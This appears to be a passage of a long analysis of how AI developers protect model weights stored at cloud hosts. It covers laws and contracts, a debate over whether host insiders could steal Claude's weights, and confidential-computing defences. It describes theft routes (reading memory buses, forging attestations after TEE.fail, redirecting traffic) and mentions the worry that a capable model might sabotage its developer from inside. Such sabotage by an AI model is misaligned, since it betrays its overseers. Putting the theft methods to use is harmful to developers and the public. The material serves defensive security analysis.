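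The Code exempts some models. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, the security duties apply only to models at least as capable as some model whose weights are already public. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he could download. In METR's example of how a company might set its own levels, the imaginary developer has to reach RAND's SL3 before building a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks as cheaply as human experts. METR does not offer the template as a recommendation and warns that its example measures may be too weak.

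Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But a cloud company's signature covers only the models it provides itself, so signing does not make Amazon a guarantor for Astra.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

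The law requires a company to describe its security but sets no minimum standard. A company that accurately described weak security would satisfy this part of the law, though the publicity might hurt its reputation. The company may remove details that would help attackers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about whether the company follows its framework. A developer therefore takes on some legal risk if it claims in its framework to bind its hosts but doesn't.

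SB 53 does not define "unreleased", so the term is less clear in California than in the European Code. It could mean weights that the public cannot download, which would include the copies on Bedrock. It could also mean the weights of a model that has not yet gone on sale, in which case the duty to describe their protection would end around the time a host receives them. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, since a thief would get the same file whether or not the model was on sale.

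OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its California framework and the public summary of its European one. The document does not include OpenAI's requirements for hosts, so the company's lawyers evidently think that neither law obliges it to publish them. The full version that a developer gives the AI Office can contain more than the public summary, so OpenAI may still describe its requirements there.

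SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or injury. If criminals copied a model from a cloud company and kept it secret, the developer might not have to report the theft under this rule. The European Code is stricter and calls for a report within five days of discovering a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights. In both cases the developer can report only what the host tells it, so its contract needs to set the host an even shorter deadline.

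New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections for models "within the large developer's control". A copy in an Amazon account that the developer's staff cannot enter might have fallen outside this wording, or it might have been covered because the developer controls the contract. The governor signed the bill in December after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

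None of these laws gives a developer a right to inspect its host. Banks often have such a right because financial regulators make them write it into their cloud contracts.

### Export conditions on data centres abroad

The American government has more direct power over hosts in other countries, because those hosts want American chips. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several dozen other countries, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to the licence. A host that breaks those conditions can lose its supply of chips.

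In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case licensing with a general system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It gave 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips, excluded China and other embargoed countries, and capped exports to everyone else. A large cloud company could avoid the caps by getting approval. An approved company had to meet security and reporting conditions and keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, with no more than 7% in any other single country.

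The diffusion rule also placed export controls on model weights for the first time. The controls covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that SB 53 later used. An American developer would have needed a licence or an exemption to put such weights in a foreign data centre, and the data centre's security would have affected whether the developer could get one. The rule was the closest the United States has come to a general legal standard for hosts.

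The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle group. The administration went back to licensing chips case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions protect weights indirectly, because the same guards and customer checks protect both the chips and the weights. However, a chip licence need not include any terms about the models that will run on the chips.

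### Two arrangements in the Emirates

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. American officials had worried about G42's ties to China and that American technology would end up there. The agreement's text is not public, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described parts of it to Reuters that May. G42 has to protect Microsoft's technology, and there are checks on customers' identities, partly to keep Chinese companies from using the computers to train models. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

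How to protect the weights was still unsettled at that point. Smith mentioned a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with its own entry restrictions. This goes further than the logical separation that Anthropic requires. Microsoft was in an unusually good position to ask for it, as an investor with a seat on G42's board. Anthropic has no comparable influence over Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's large investors.

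OpenAI is involved in the Emirates too, through a data centre project with G42 announced in May 2025. In a paper on OpenAI for Countries, its programme for such partnerships, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will get access to its models or systems there without its "direct approval". It will assess the risk before sending each new model abroad, and it accepts that some models may be unsuitable for some places. It also consults the American officials who oversee export controls. The paper does not mention G42 or set out any contract, so these are OpenAI's intentions for overseas partners in general.

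Taken literally, OpenAI's promise on access is stronger than any of Anthropic's nine controls. OpenAI would approve each person itself, whereas Anthropic's list lets the host decide which of its engineers may log in. OpenAI has not published a similar promise for Astra on Bedrock, though a thief could steal the same weights in Virginia. The difference probably reflects Washington's concerns about the Gulf more than a comparison of the two companies' security.

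| Source of the duty | Who must do what | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 measures | Hosts must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's | Through contracts; the policy is voluntary | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's measures for Astra | OpenAI isolates, monitors and encrypts; testers receive recommendations | Company policy; no public rule for hosts | OpenAI |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers protect the model and its physical infrastructure | The Act binds; the Code is voluntary | The European Commission's AI Office |
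| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | Yes, for developers | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general and a new state office |
| US chip export licences | Exporters and overseas data centres meet the conditions of each licence | Yes | The Commerce Department |
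| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | G42 protects Microsoft's technology; customers are subject to checks | Yes, by contract | Microsoft, with arbitration in London |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI approves everyone with access and reviews each new model first | A public promise; contracts unpublished | OpenAI |

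## The case that a model is no safer than its host

Contracts, codes and export licences are mostly written for a host that wants to protect the weights from outside thieves. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies whose machines run them, because a host could steal the weights itself. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

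Habryka published the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Claude was coming to Microsoft's Foundry, a partnership he thought made the problem worse. He had sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two earlier.

### The argument

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. Habryka found nothing in the policy that exempted Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so he took Anthropic to have promised that the weights would be safe from any espionage team that one of these companies might put together.

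Because so many cloud regions offered Claude, Habryka then inferred that the weights were in ordinary data centres, without the precautions of clouds built for secret government work. If a senior executive at a host ordered a theft, he argued, the company's staff could walk up to a machine running Claude. They could alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model went to a different machine. Anthropic probably had no cameras in these buildings, he wrote, and even with cameras it could hardly confirm that they covered the right machines. Once the staff had the hardware to themselves, they could extract the weights "without too much difficulty". Anthropic had promised to defend against theft by such a team and probably couldn't, so he thought it was in violation.

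He did not call this especially reckless, and he was not sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything.

His claim about the location of the weights holds up well for Amazon, because AWS keeps accounts for model developers in every Bedrock region. The number of regions is weaker evidence of where Google keeps weights, because Google can answer a request from a region other than the customer's. But Google still hosts Claude, and a thief would need access to only one data centre to steal the weights.

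Habryka was probably wrong to take the Foundry announcement to mean that Claude's weights were going to Microsoft's data centres at the time. In a postscript, he guessed that many less capable attackers could now steal them, because Microsoft's data-centre security had a worse reputation than Amazon's or Google's, though he stressed that he was not confident of this. But the version of Claude that runs on Azure's own machines became generally available only in June 2026, about seven months after he wrote. Unless Anthropic was renting computers from Microsoft for its own service, the weights were not yet in Microsoft's data centres when he wrote the postscript.

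### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Whether the promise covered a host's staff depends partly on a footnote that Anthropic had changed six months earlier. The footnote limits what Anthropic promised about "internal employees", who are on the policy's list of attackers to stop. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an unusually capable engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic excluded every "sophisticated insider", meaning anyone inside who has access to "systems that process model weights" or can request time-limited access. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and activated ASL-3 eight days after it took effect.

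Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons scenarios it worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one that defeats the safeguards for nearly any request) was more likely than theft to lead to that. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. Anthropic also required ASL-3 security for models that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, but its main concern there was that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

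The day after ASL-3 came into force, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that outsiders did not know how many employees had this kind of access and that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. He guessed that the group might include anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the staff.

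He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these people and still stop organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promises to stop such an intruder, because he is an outsider. But on the network he looks much like the employee, and some of the best defences against him, such as requiring a second person's approval, also hinder a dishonest employee. A company that could stop the intruder should be able to stop many dishonest employees too, which makes it harder to see why Anthropic needed the exclusion.

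Greenblatt disagreed about the stakes too. As models become more valuable, more people will want to steal them for money, and a stolen copy could spread to people with worse intentions. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. He suspected that Anthropic had changed the footnote because it could not meet the old standard in time, but he acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. He also thought other companies' commitments were mostly weaker.

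### Whether a host's staff are insiders

If people at a host count as insiders, the exclusion may cover the executives and engineers in Habryka's scenario, and Anthropic would have promised nothing about them. Version 2.2 mostly suggests that they don't count. The footnote qualifies "internal employees", and an Amazon data-centre manager is not internal to Anthropic. In the changelog, Anthropic defends the exclusion by referring to a "relatively small number of employees". The policy covers other companies under separate headings, "third-party environments" and "supply chain", and its insider risk programme under "workforce". Habryka reported discussing the question with five to fifteen people, many of whom knew something about security, and said they did not share Anthropic's reading. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, which agreed with him, though their agreement may be weak evidence.

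The broader reading has some support. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access and does not mention an employer. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, searched for "insider risk" and found a page by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported his view. But CISA's definition covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, which can include a supplier's staff. Another commenter searched RAND's report on securing model weights, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance. One passage gives company employees as an example of insiders, so others could also count, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

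Karnofsky also thought the category was natural, because it is hard to secure anything against people whose jobs give them access to it, and because a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vet its members. A host has weaker reasons to do so. Amazon chooses which of its engineers get access, but Anthropic would bear much of the loss if Amazon chose badly.

Habryka argued that the broad definition led to absurd results. Under it, he said, Anthropic could send the unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy because the executive would count as an insider. He estimated that the definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who fitted the definition, and that he didn't think thousands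 of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

Under version 2.2, if the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic could therefore adopt the broad reading without breaking its own rules. But readers had no way of knowing which reading the company had adopted, so the rule is a poor defence against the complaint that the policy misled them.

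Anthropic's exclusion of about ten non-state groups with state-level abilities may fit the hosts better. Habryka rejected this argument because the theft would require neither a state's support nor attacks on unknown flaws, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. But Anthropic described these groups by their abilities, not their methods. Google has a larger budget than many governments and a well-known team that searches for unknown flaws. A lawyer could make a decent case that all three hosts belong on the list, although neither of the Anthropic employees who answered Habryka tried to.

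### Anthropic's answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud platforms, and that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. Clinton said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even if a senior executive wanted them to. If so, he would accept that Anthropic was complying with its policy, at least on everything outside the postscript. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added a few remarks off the record.

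Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic can apply a standard in every data centre even if that standard leaves out some of the people who run the centres. Clinton did not publicly claim that the hosts were unable to take the weights.

Karnofsky also first called the scenario out of scope because of the May update. For models at this level, he was mostly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them. He did not think a host's executives stealing from a partner would add much to that risk, though it might with more capable models. Habryka found this reasonable but thought readers of the policy would not have guessed it.

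Karnofsky narrowed his reading as the exchange went on, saying he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but was still not sure why the policy referred instead to systems that process weights. In a later comment, he wrote that the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop included partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

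Under this reading, the promise does cover most of the people in Habryka's scenario. A technician who can open a server normally has no permission to handle the weights, and neither does the manager who sends him. Whether Anthropic kept its promise then depends on whether such people could get the weights out. Karnofsky thought this would be quite difficult, Habryka thought it wouldn't be, and the discussion largely ended there.

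Anthropic's promise still leaves out people at the host who have authorised access. An on-call engineer who can request an hour's access to a server running Claude would be a sophisticated insider under the policy's literal wording, if a host's staff can be insiders at all. Under Karnofsky's narrower reading, she would be one only if her permission extended to the weights. An executive who wanted a copy might do better to pressure her than to send a technician to open up the server, and the promise would not cover that. Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone at the hosts might have authorised access to the weights. He estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had the opportunity and a motive to take them but fell outside the promise.

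### Getting the weights out of a running machine

Someone who controls the hardware can try to copy the weights from a running machine's memory or intercept them on the way there. Habryka thought this extremely difficult to prevent if the attacker has unlimited physical access. He cited a paper in which Anthropic sets out what a data centre would need to make such theft nearly impossible. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts lacked them.

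That inference is sensible but indirect. Anthropic could have published its wishes for the whole industry even if its hosts already met some of them, and their arrangements for Claude are secret. Habryka also mentioned one or two Anthropic employees whose reactions did not suggest they thought the company could defend against senior insiders at its hosts. But he said they were not up to date on the subject, so this adds little evidence.

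Dave Kasten defended the hosts in an earlier discussion of the same problem. As he understood it, the weights run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that the machine's operator should not be able to read. A separate secure device releases the decryption keys only when the machine needs them. The buildings are designed to limit what insiders can do, and the same companies run top-secret clouds for the US government, so they presumably know how to deal with disloyal staff. Kasten complained that Habryka had shown only that Anthropic has to trust its hosts, as most cloud customers do, and had not identified which of the hosts' other controls would fail. He conceded that large cloud companies employ former government hackers who broke into well-defended networks.

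Habryka replied that an Amazon executive could have someone manipulate the hardware to write the unencrypted weights to storage, or have them read the weights off the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory. He conceded that the top-secret clouds might resist this, but Claude also runs in Amazon's ordinary data centres. He offered to bet at two to one on what an independent expert would conclude. Kasten's account would be a strong answer if accurate, but he gave it as his understanding and offered no evidence that Anthropic's hosts run Claude this way.

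Another commenter had better evidence, at least about Amazon. AWS builds its servers around its Nitro System, which it designed so that no employee, however senior, can log in as an administrator and copy customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. But the review is more reassuring about a dishonest engineer than about Amazon as a company. Amazon designs Nitro and issues its updates, so a conspiracy among senior enough staff could in principle change the system. Blocking administrator logins also doesn't stop someone from opening a server and attaching probes to it.

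There appears to be no public case of anyone extracting the weights from a machine running Claude. Habryka is probably right that a skilled team with its company's full support could do it on ordinary hardware. But many people in the data centre would have to cooperate or fail to notice, so he seems too confident that it would be easy.

### Whether a host would want to

All three hosts develop their own AI models, and Google's Gemini competes directly with Claude. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He gave no data for either number. The year ends in November 2026, but a successful theft might well stay secret, so we may never know how good the second guess was.

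Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve of it, at least until AI became far more capable. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak made the same objection more bluntly on Twitter, saying that Microsoft stood to lose far more from being caught than it could gain from stealing, and that the executives responsible would go to prison.

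Habryka agreed that stealing Claude's weights looked like a bad bet for Microsoft at the time but thought this could change within months. He imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that the theft made that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of discovery was below 10%. On those numbers, the theft would add about 3% to Microsoft's value on average, before counting losses from discovery. Even with a 10% chance of discovery, the company would still gain on average as long as exposure cost it less than 30% of its value.

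This calculation treats Microsoft as a single decision-maker, but the executives who gave the order would receive only a small part of the gain and could go to prison. Habryka answered that executives under pressure do sometimes commit crimes, citing Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests although, in his view, it had much less to gain.

The hosts also make money from Anthropic's success. Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company and may invest up to $20 billion more, according to Ojha's newsletter article *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*. Anthropic has committed to spend up to $100 billion on AWS over ten years. If Amazon were caught stealing the weights, it would put that investment and revenue at risk and give its other cloud customers a reason to leave. Google's interests are more mixed because it supplies Anthropic with computers but also sells a rival model. Even so, each company's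 share of Claude's sales already gives it, legally, much of what it might hope to gain by theft.

A weak motive makes theft unlikely, but it does not help Anthropic much against the charge of breaking its policy, because Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams unlikely to try. Habryka also pointed out that a carmaker such as Toyota would have little use for Claude's weights, while another AI developer would have a great deal. A promise that excluded three of the most likely corporate thieves would cover much less than most readers would expect.

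### The definition since 2025

Habryka's charge that Anthropic broke its policy is weaker than his claim that the weights are no safer than their host, because the charge depends on the policy's wording. If the policy excluded everyone at a host who could reach the machines from the threats it covers, the charge fails however easy the theft would be. If it excluded only people with authorised access to the weights, the charge holds as long as others at the host could extract them, which is likely but unproven. The claim about hosts holds under either reading unless the hardware can keep the host from accessing the weights.

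Habryka later accepted that Anthropic's position was "not wholly inconsistent", though he still thought it stretched the word "insider" too far. He would have preferred an explicit exemption for major computing providers. Failing that, he wanted Anthropic to use a different word for the people it excluded, or at least to define "insider". Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

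That version was the February 2026 rewrite, which excluded the same attackers as before. The wording still matters because, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, ASL-3 remains Anthropic's minimum for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic has since corrected other unclear passages. In April 2026, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, it rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But Anthropic's published summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 mention neither a definition of "insider" nor an exemption for hosts.

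## The case for hardware that hides the weights from the host

If Habryka is right that a host's staff could copy Claude from a running machine, a stricter contract won't stop them. A developer could instead require confidential computing, which aims to prevent a machine's operator from reading what the machine is processing. If it worked fully, Anthropic could give its model to a cloud company without having to trust the company's staff.

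A machine can't run a model without usable weights in its memory, so encrypting the weights file is not enough to hide them from the host. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

Confidential computing therefore keeps the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, of the kind Kasten described. The processor blocks every other program, including the operating system, from the enclave's memory and disables the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. A developer can use an enclave to hide the weights from the host, to hide customers' prompts, or both.

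### How a protected machine gets the key

Suppose a developer wants a cloud company to run its model on a new server. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads the encrypted file to the host's ordinary storage, where nobody can read it without the key. The key stays on a separate computer, the key server.

The host then switches on the new server and launches the enclave, which contains a small program for loading and running models. As each piece of software starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, and a remote computer checks whether the fingerprint is correct. The integrity checks that Anthropic requires of partners use similar fingerprints, but the host's own systems check them.

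The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it. The chip then produces an attestation, a document that lists the fingerprints and the public key, and signs it with its own secret key. The enclave sends the attestation to the key server.

The key server first checks the signature to confirm that a genuine chip produced the document. It then compares the fingerprints with those of the builds the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back over the host's network, where the host can't read it. The enclave decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights inside protected memory, and starts answering requests. If an engineer at the host had changed the program to save the weights to a disk, the fingerprint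 would have changed and the key server would not have sent the key.

This procedure prevents the easier of the thefts Habryka described. A host that redirected network traffic to send a new copy of the model to another machine would get only the encrypted file.

Large models run mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those chips too. Some accelerators have a protected mode and can sign attestations themselves. If an accelerator lacks this mode, the developer can let only the enclave communicate with it. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the weights travel unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator.

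*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), an Anthropic post that accompanied the study, describes a design the company was working on for accelerators without full protection. A small loader handles the decrypted weights, and the rest of the software treats the loader as if it were an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs whose code several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has then signed. This lets Anthropic keep changing most of its software without giving that software access to the weights.

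But this design still depended heavily on the host. Anthropic said the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not well established. Until it was, the company would rely on its computing providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A host's executives could order their staff to tamper with both. The design Anthropic described in 2025 would do more to stop an intruder in Anthropic's own software than to stop Amazon or Google.

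### What the developer still has to trust

Even with full hardware support, the developer has to trust the chip maker, the firmware, the approved code and the key server.

An attestation proves little if someone other than the chip can sign it. The chip's signing key depends on secrets that the maker builds into the hardware, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. The chip's maker may also be the host. Amazon designs both Nitro and its Trainium accelerators, and Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. If Amazon made the chip, issued its updates and ran the data center, an attestation from that chip would be Amazon vouching for itself. With chips from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, the developer at least divides its trust between the chipmaker and the host.

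The host controls some of the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. AMD designed its protection to hold even if the host tampers with the motherboard's firmware. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that a flaw named Fabricked defeated this design, letting a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations. On Intel's chips, a host might infer some of an enclave's data by watching how the enclave used shared parts of the machine. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that carefully written software inside the enclave can prevent this.

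Attestation shows which program the machine loaded, but it does not show that the program is correct, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out. A bug in the loader or in one of the many software libraries it uses could let an attacker take over the enclave from inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend minimizing outside software in the enclave and letting every party read the source code.

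The parties also need to know that the finished program matches the code they read. If the host builds the program, it could add a way to leak the weights, and if the developer builds it, the program could leak customers' data. They can solve this with a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical. The developer also has to withdraw its approval from old builds when it finds a flaw in them. Otherwise an attacker could load an old version that is still approved and exploit the flaw.

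Security depends heavily on where the developer puts the key server. The host's own key service is the most convenient choice because it usually works with enclaves from the start. But it gives the host physical and network access to the system that guards the key, which defeats much of the purpose of hiding the weights from the host. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also change the rule about who may have the key. The developer can avoid both problems by running its own key server elsewhere, but it must then build the server securely and connect it to the host over an outside network. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a third arrangement, in which an enclave generates the key and never releases it.

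Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt a particularly dangerous model. This would suit a model with a few approved users. A popular service starts new servers all the time, so its key server would rarely be offline.

The host has the encrypted file and could store a copy in the hope that the key leaks later. By then the model would probably be out of date as a product, but it might still be dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

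### Which chips support it, and what it costs

Nvidia's Hopper and newer Blackwell GPUs have a protected mode and work with processors that protect a whole virtual machine, such as Intel's with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's with SEV-SNP. Hosts already rent out some of this equipment. Google Cloud, for example, offers confidential machines with H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

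*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, reported that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that the TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Protecting only the Nvidia machines would leave copies of the weights on the other chips exposed.

Support also differs between generations of Nvidia's chips. A large model needs several GPUs working together, and on Hopper the host has to give one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. On Blackwell, the host can divide the group among customers. But the host runs the software that controls the connections between the GPUs, and Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that the customer's attestation does not yet cover that software. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which develops confidential computing software.

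Yin and Wang also describe a gap in the encryption. The weights are encrypted when they pass between the processor and the GPU, but not in the GPU's own memory, where access controls protect them instead. This partly explains why the GPU loses almost no speed in protected mode. In one test, Nvidia's B300 did the multiplications that make up most of a model's work at 99.8% of its normal speed.

The slowdown comes mostly from moving data and instructions between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether the protection was on. Each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection on.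 When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions in advance, the slowdown fell to 4%.

Real models showed a similar pattern. With well-tuned software, a model of 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Untuned software or unfavourable workloads could reduce performance by 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs ran 10–13% slower, because the GPUs exchange much more encrypted data. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% when serving models on the B300, but changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their main tests. They ran most of their tests only once, so their figures are less certain than Asad and Grunseid's.

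A developer would need about 3% more machines to serve the same customers if the loss were 3%, and about 37% more if it were 27%. The lower figure is far below the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated for monitoring Astra. Faster chips can increase the relative loss because the GPU finishes its work sooner and then sits idle until more data arrives. With the same serving software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26% on the B300.

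The largest commercial models may do worse than these tests suggest. Asad and Grunseid's eight GPUs had about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory between them, while Anthropic has described its weights as "multi-terabyte". Unless Anthropic compresses the weights before serving the model, they would need more than one of these machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, which they expected to be harder to protect efficiently.

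No developer of a leading model appears to have announced that it uses this hardware to hide the weights from its hosts. In a June 2025 post, Anthropic said its own work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what features would result. *Security Model*, from the Canadian developer Cohere, presents the company's confidential service, Model Vault Encrypted, as protection for customers' prompts and answers, which a service can provide without hiding the weights. Kasten may still be right that hosts already run Claude inside enclaves, since neither Anthropic nor the hosts publish the details, but Anthropic's post makes it less likely that full protection was in place then.

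### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that broke the protection on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker has to attach a device to the machine, and the researchers built theirs from ordinary parts for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A host already has the physical access and the control of the operating system that an outsider would find hard to get together.

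The researchers extracted secret keys, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation and run AI software without any protection. This is worse for a developer than losing the secrets on one machine, because a host with a stolen signing key could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the key server would send it the key to the weights.

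Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that its protection does not cover such attacks. AMD did release updates in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope too. But a software update would not remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces it to the way the processor encrypts memory, which only new hardware can change.

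The vendors' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest administrator, none of whom can normally open the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the customer distrusts the operator of the hypervisor but trusts the owner of the building not to attack running machines physically. The operator and the owner are usually the same company. In Habryka's scenario, that company's executives send technicians to the machine, which is the kind of attack the chip makers trust the company not to carry out.

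*TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the chip's attestation, on the grounds that a cloud company's guarded data centre is harder to attack physically than a machine in an unknown place. The endorsement would help a developer reject a stolen server in a garage, but if the host provides the endorsement, the developer is trusting the host again.

Current hardware therefore protects the weights much better against a host's individual employees than against the host itself. An administrator working remotely could no longer copy the weights from memory. A company willing to tamper with its own servers probably still could, although it would need equipment, expertise and more people willing to keep the secret. RAND's SL4 calls for enclaves that resist physical attack, so servers with the affected Intel and AMD processors do not appear to meet it.

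### Capping how fast data can leave

A developer can also set an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. Because the weights fill terabytes and the model's answers are short pieces of text, a cap that customers never notice can make stealing the weights very slow.

If outbound traffic is capped at 10 megabytes per second, copying out two terabytes of model weights would take about 2.3 days. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 231 days. The cap gives defenders time to notice a steady, unexplained flow of data, though it doesn't stop the theft. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would cut the 231 days to about 58.

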